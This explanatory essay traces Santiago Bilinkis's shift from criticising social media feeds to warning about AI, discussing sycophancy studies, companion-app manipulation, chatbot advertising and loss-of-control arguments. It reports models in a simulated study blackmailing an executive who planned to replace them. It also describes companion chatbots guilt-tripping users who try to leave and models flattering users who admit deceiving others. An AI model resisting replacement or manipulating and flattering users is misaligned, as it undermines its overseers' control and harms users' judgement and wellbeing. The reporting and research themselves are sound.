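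Australia has the best-known rule of this kind. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so risk fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, while children and parents face no penalty. By mid-January 2026 the platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is the number of accounts rather than children, and some children will have opened new accounts with a false age or watched videos without logging in. The law also doesn't require platforms to change their design, so Australians can join the same feeds at 16, with the same autoplay and notifications.

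In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommendation algorithm. It also found that users could dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools too easily, a weakness similar to that of Netflix's question. The Commission suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommendations. TikTok rejected the findings and can contest them before the Commission makes a final decision. That decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

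The Commission's proposals resemble Bilinkis's 2018 column more than his 2019 advice, and unlike Australia's age limit, they would also help adults. Design rules also pose a problem, because regulators must decide which features go too far, and many people like a feed tailored to their taste. Bilinkis has since moved towards regulation, at least for AI. In November 2026 he called for limits and rules on its development, as Hadad (2026) reported in *Si creamos una especie o criatura más inteligente que nosotros*.

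## From feeds to chatbots: his writing and warnings on AI (2023–2026)

By then Bilinkis had been warning about AI for three years. In 2023 he and the Argentine neuroscientist Mariano Sigman published *Artificial*, a book mainly about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. Many people first used it through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. In a 2023 podcast interview, Multiverses' *Santiago Bilinkis — Artificial Intelligence*, he recalled how his early optimism had faded by his second book. He said ChatGPT then changed everything again, mainly by giving ordinary people a way to use AI.

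### Benefits and dangers in *Artificial*

Penguin Random House describes the authors as cautious but says they "huyen del pesimismo" (flee from pessimism). According to Miranda Baires's (2025) review in a Salvadoran journal, *Artificial. La nueva Inteligencia y el contorno de la humano*, they found both promise and danger in most of the fields they covered. For example, software might detect mental health problems early, but it keeps asking people for sensitive information. The authors also asked who could guarantee that new jobs would make up for the ones AI destroys. In 2019 Bilinkis had expected technology to change people's tasks without eliminating their jobs.

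Sigman and Bilinkis explained that people give a neural network a "función de valor" (value function) that defines what to maximise, and the network learns how to do it. The feeds that Bilinkis criticised in 2019 work the same way, often with viewing time as the goal.

The discussion of psychology repeats the 2019 complaints. Miranda Baires lists algorithms that capture attention, an obsession with beauty and popularity, and a false sense of being connected. The authors point to the rapid rise in anxiety, eating disorders and depression among young people, and conclude that people have much to gain and much to lose from interacting with AI. The rise is weak evidence about the effects of chatbots, because it began years before most people had used one.

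Sigman has sounded calmer than his co-author. He told Martínez Ron (2023) that AI gives people great power to manipulate others, but that history is full of manipulation without it. He liked to use a chatbot as a sparring partner for testing ideas.

### A car or a bicycle for the mind

The book also warns of "sedentarismo cognitivo" (cognitive sedentarism), the loss of mental abilities that people stop exercising. Bilinkis explained to Multiverses a comparison between cars and bicycles that came from Sigman, a keen cyclist. A car takes people a long way without effort, but those who drive everywhere lose their fitness. A bicycle also takes them further than walking, but they still have to pedal. A student who has a chatbot write an essay is taking the car, while one who writes a draft and asks the chatbot for objections is riding the bicycle.

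Bilinkis accepted that people can safely lose some abilities, such as lighting a fire without matches, but he worried about the loss of writing and critical thinking, especially among poor children who get little schooling. He hoped that AI could give each child a personal tutor, but pointed out that the tutor would be on the same phone as TikTok, and compared this to sending a child to a junk food restaurant to buy carrots. He thought people would probably rely too much on the car. At a business event in November 2023, he put the danger more strongly, saying that people who delegate cognitive tasks to machines risk losing the ability to think, according to La Nación (2023).

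Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report an experiment that comes close to testing the comparison in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. In a later exam without help, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, whereas the hint-giving version did little or no harm. These results support Bilinkis's worry about the car, at least for school mathematics. They also show that design can make a chatbot more like a bicycle, although the hint-giving version didn't raise exam scores.

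### Falling in love with a machine

Bilinkis's more unusual idea in the Multiverses interview was that AI could do harm by making people fall in love with it. He began with TikTok, which shows new users fairly random videos for three or four days while it learns their tastes. Then, he said, "something magical happens" and everything the app shows is amazing. He thought a machine could learn what makes each person fall in love in the same way. Since people are most vulnerable when they are in love, he saw making them fall in love as the best way to get them to do something.

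He described two dangers here without separating them. In the comparison with TikTok, a company uses software to exploit people for profit. He also spoke of computers deciding for themselves to make people fall in love. He argued that machines would not need violence to dominate humans, just as people can catch a less intelligent animal by baiting a trap. The first danger extends the argument of his 2019 book, while the second requires a machine with its own aims.

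He thought such a seduction might be "impossible to stop". A few minutes later he said he was not very pessimistic, because people who cannot get rid of their biases can still learn to recognise them and act against their instincts. The two views are hard to reconcile, and his 2019 remarks on idealised photographs had the same problem.

Bilinkis also told the podcast that he had recently invested in a company that wanted to train AI to imitate people who had died, so that relatives could keep asking them questions. He was thinking of his grandparents, who had emigrated from Europe between the wars and whom he had never asked about their lives. He expected the technology to be "extremely positive". But it could create strong attachments, and a grieving person talking to an imitation of a dead parent is about as vulnerable as a person in love. If the company charged by the month, it would profit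 from prolonged grief.

### What he carried over from 2019

Bilinkis made some of the connections between feeds and AI himself. In the 2023 interview he described how apps exploit people's weaknesses, which he said was the subject of his previous book, and called for schools to teach pupils about it. He also predicted that feeds would become more powerful once companies could generate a video for a single viewer instead of relying on what other people had filmed. Meta took a step in that direction in September 2025 with Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, though it did not make each video for one person.

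In January 2026 Bilinkis published *Santiago Bilinkis con Pedro Rosemblat* (Bilinkis, 2026), an interview from the Argentine streaming channel Gelatina. He and Rosemblat first discussed how social networks no longer show people much from their friends, and then how addictive TikTok is. They went on to "lo chupamedias que es ChatGPT" (what a suck-up ChatGPT is), manipulation through the phone, and possible regulation. The order suggests that Bilinkis saw flattery and addictive feeds as related problems, but it doesn't suggest that he blamed the same business model for both.

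| Argument about feeds | Counterpart in AI | Did Bilinkis connect them? |
|---|---|---|
| Software learns what holds each person's attention | Software learns what makes each person fall in love | Yes, in 2023 |
| Algorithms choose among existing videos | AI makes a video for one viewer | Yes, in 2023 |
| Feeds are addictive | Chatbots flatter their users | He discussed them together in 2026 |
| Likes offer public approval | A chatbot offers private approval at any hour | No, this is an inference |
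| Free services sell attention to advertisers | Free chatbots carry advertisements | No, this is an inference |

Bilinkis also devoted an episode in June 2025 to urging people to use AI more, the same month he was offering his "not to do" list for recovering digital freedom. The two positions are compatible if people use AI for work they direct and check, since his objection in 2019 was to passive use rather than to technology. But telling people to use AI more is poor advice on its own. The Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot used AI a lot and learned less, and someone who follows the advice by confiding in a chatbot every evening may develop the kind of dependence he warned about.

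### Flattery and emotional dependence

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. Myra Cheng and colleagues measured it in 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

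That last result gives companies a reason to tolerate flattery, much as longer viewing times give them a reason to tolerate insulting posts. Despite the paper's title, the result does not show dependence, because people can want to return after one conversation without finding it hard to stop.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days because it had made the model too eager to please. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Asking users what they wanted had looked promising as a remedy for feeds, since ranking Twitter posts that way reduced the anger users saw, but ChatGPT users' ratings encouraged flattery because people can sincerely like an answer that misleads them.

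Evidence on emotional dependence is more mixed. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to end up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants decided how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The assigned conditions had mixed effects. For instance, participants assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent than those who chose their own. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether using one is worse than using none.

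OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be 1.2 million people out of 800 million. Bilinkis was right that people can become attached to software, but his claim that nobody could resist goes well beyond this evidence. If the estimate is even roughly correct, almost everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week showed no such signs.

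Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, come closest to what he described in 2023. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes from users of six popular apps. More than a third of the time, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving with tactics such as making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity in the app after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. One of the six apps, the wellness app Flourish, used none of these tactics, so companion apps can be offered without them.

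### How chatbots earn money

The buyer, seller and product argument from 2019 applies only to some chatbots. Many companies charge individuals a monthly subscription or charge businesses by usage. A company that charges a flat monthly fee has the same weaker motive to keep people using its product that Netflix had before it sold advertising, and it also has to pay for the computing power each further conversation uses. A company that charges businesses for each request earns more when they use more, but those businesses can check whether the work is worth the bill.

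With advertising, however, the company gains from every extra conversation that earns more than it costs to run. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in the United States for adults on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go. It promised that advertisers would not influence the answers or see users' conversations. That month its rival Anthropic said it would keep ads out of its chatbot, Claude, partly because they would create an incentive to increase engagement. In December 2025 Meta had begun using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which posts and ads to show them.

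OpenAI has said that it doesn't measure ChatGPT's success by time spent. In August 2025 it said it cared more about whether people got what they came for, though it also paid attention to whether they came back each day, week or month. People may return often simply because the product is useful, but a company that earns advertising money from each visit has a reason to encourage more of them. By 2026, then, free chatbots were moving towards the model Bilinkis had criticised. But the flattery of 2025 came before the advertisements, so he could not blame advertising for it.

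### The warnings of 2026

In the autumn of 2026 Bilinkis spoke increasingly about dangers to humanity as a whole, but he still gave practical advice. On 22 October, in *Bilinkis sobre la IA* (Fleiderman, 2026), an interview for the series *Malditos Optimistas* (Damned Optimists), he called AI the most important technological change in history. He advised innovators to start from a problem, test a prototype and accept failure as part of the process. He also hoped that medicine would extend people's youthful years.

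Eight days later a Colombian news site carried a much darker message. He could not imagine what the world would be like in two years and would not want to be in our children's place, according to Aponte (2026), in *No quisiera estar en el lugar de nuestros hijos*. In 2023 he had also guessed that everything would be different in two years, but he had added that he might be completely wrong and that a machine with general intelligence could be 50 years away. He has also discussed how AI could kill everyone, on the streaming channel Luzu, as reported by Gallardo, in *¿Cómo la IA podría matarnos a todos?*

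In his best-known statement, which appeared on 27 November, he told Hadad that if people create a species or creature more intelligent than themselves, it is "ridículo" (ridiculous) to think that people will set the rules. In the interview he also warned that AI could multiply disinformation, make cyberattacks easier and deepen social manipulation, but he thought there was still time to debate limits.

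People can use AI for disinformation and cyberattacks while keeping it under their control. A fraudster, for example, can have it write thousands of messages, each suited to its recipient. Such misuse had been Bilinkis's first concern in 2023, when he told Multiverses that his pessimism was "more about human stupidity than computer intelligence". He feared then that the first country to build a very powerful AI would use it to stop others from building one.

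### Why loss of control is a different argument

When a feed keeps someone awake, the company still controls it. The company chose the feed's goal, profits from the result, and can change the software if it has to, as Meta agreed to do for teenagers. The user can also delete the app. Loss of control means that the people who built a system can no longer correct it or switch it off. It could then harm people who had never used it, and turning off notifications would not protect them.

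Researchers who worry about this usually start with the problem that developers cannot write down everything they want, so they train a system towards a goal that only approximates it. A system that plans well then has a reason to prevent people from changing it or shutting it down, because it could not reach that goal afterwards. If it is also better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, it may succeed. Feeds are an everyday example of the first step, since viewing time only approximates what users want. Neither feeds nor a jury's finding that Instagram harmed a child is evidence for the later steps.

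Bilinkis relied more on a comparison between species. In the last chapter of *Artificial*, he and Sigman wrote that the most intelligent species sets the rules, and that machines might follow human instructions in their "childhood" but would eventually set the rules. His November warning repeated this idea with more urgency. Earlier in the book, in a passage that Miranda Baires quoted, he and Sigman imagined something more intelligent deciding whether people go free, on leads or in cages.

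A weakness of the comparison is that humans evolved in competition with other animals, while an intelligent machine might not want to rule anyone. Bilinkis suggested this in 2023, when he said that machines might feel attached to humans as children do to their parents, though he admitted that this could be naive. The argument from badly specified goals is stronger because it does not assume that machines want to rule.

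His call for limits is compatible with his claim that people will not set the rules, but only if people set the limits before such a machine exists. Those limits may have to include not building it. They would have to restrict what companies develop, whereas the age limits and design rules for social media restrict how companies offer existing products.

Alexander Ditzend, the president of the Sociedad Argentina de Inteligencia Artificial (Argentine Society of Artificial Intelligence), sees less danger. In *No hay evidencia* (Menghini, 2026), published on 19 October, he said there was no evidence that AI endangers humanity. He said it had "gigantic" potential to change people's lives and that organisations should adopt it with "conciencia" (awareness). He was giving the society's view, not answering Bilinkis, whose interview with Hadad came more than a month later. La Voz describes Ditzend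 as the founder of the society, a non-profit, and as a consultant who helps organisations develop AI products. He has a professional interest in the adoption of AI, and Bilinkis has one in the demand for talks about it, but neither interest is evidence of who is right.

Ditzend is correct if he means that AI has not yet brought humanity close to destruction, but researchers have seen warning signs. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 leading models control of email accounts in simulated companies. Models from every developer they tested sometimes resorted to harmful acts, such as blackmailing an executive who planned to replace them. The researchers had designed the scenarios to leave few other options, so the results do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but they do show that a model can act against the people in charge of it without anyone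 telling it to. Bilinkis is worried about machines more capable than any that exist today, and the lack of a catastrophe so far is little evidence that those would be safe.
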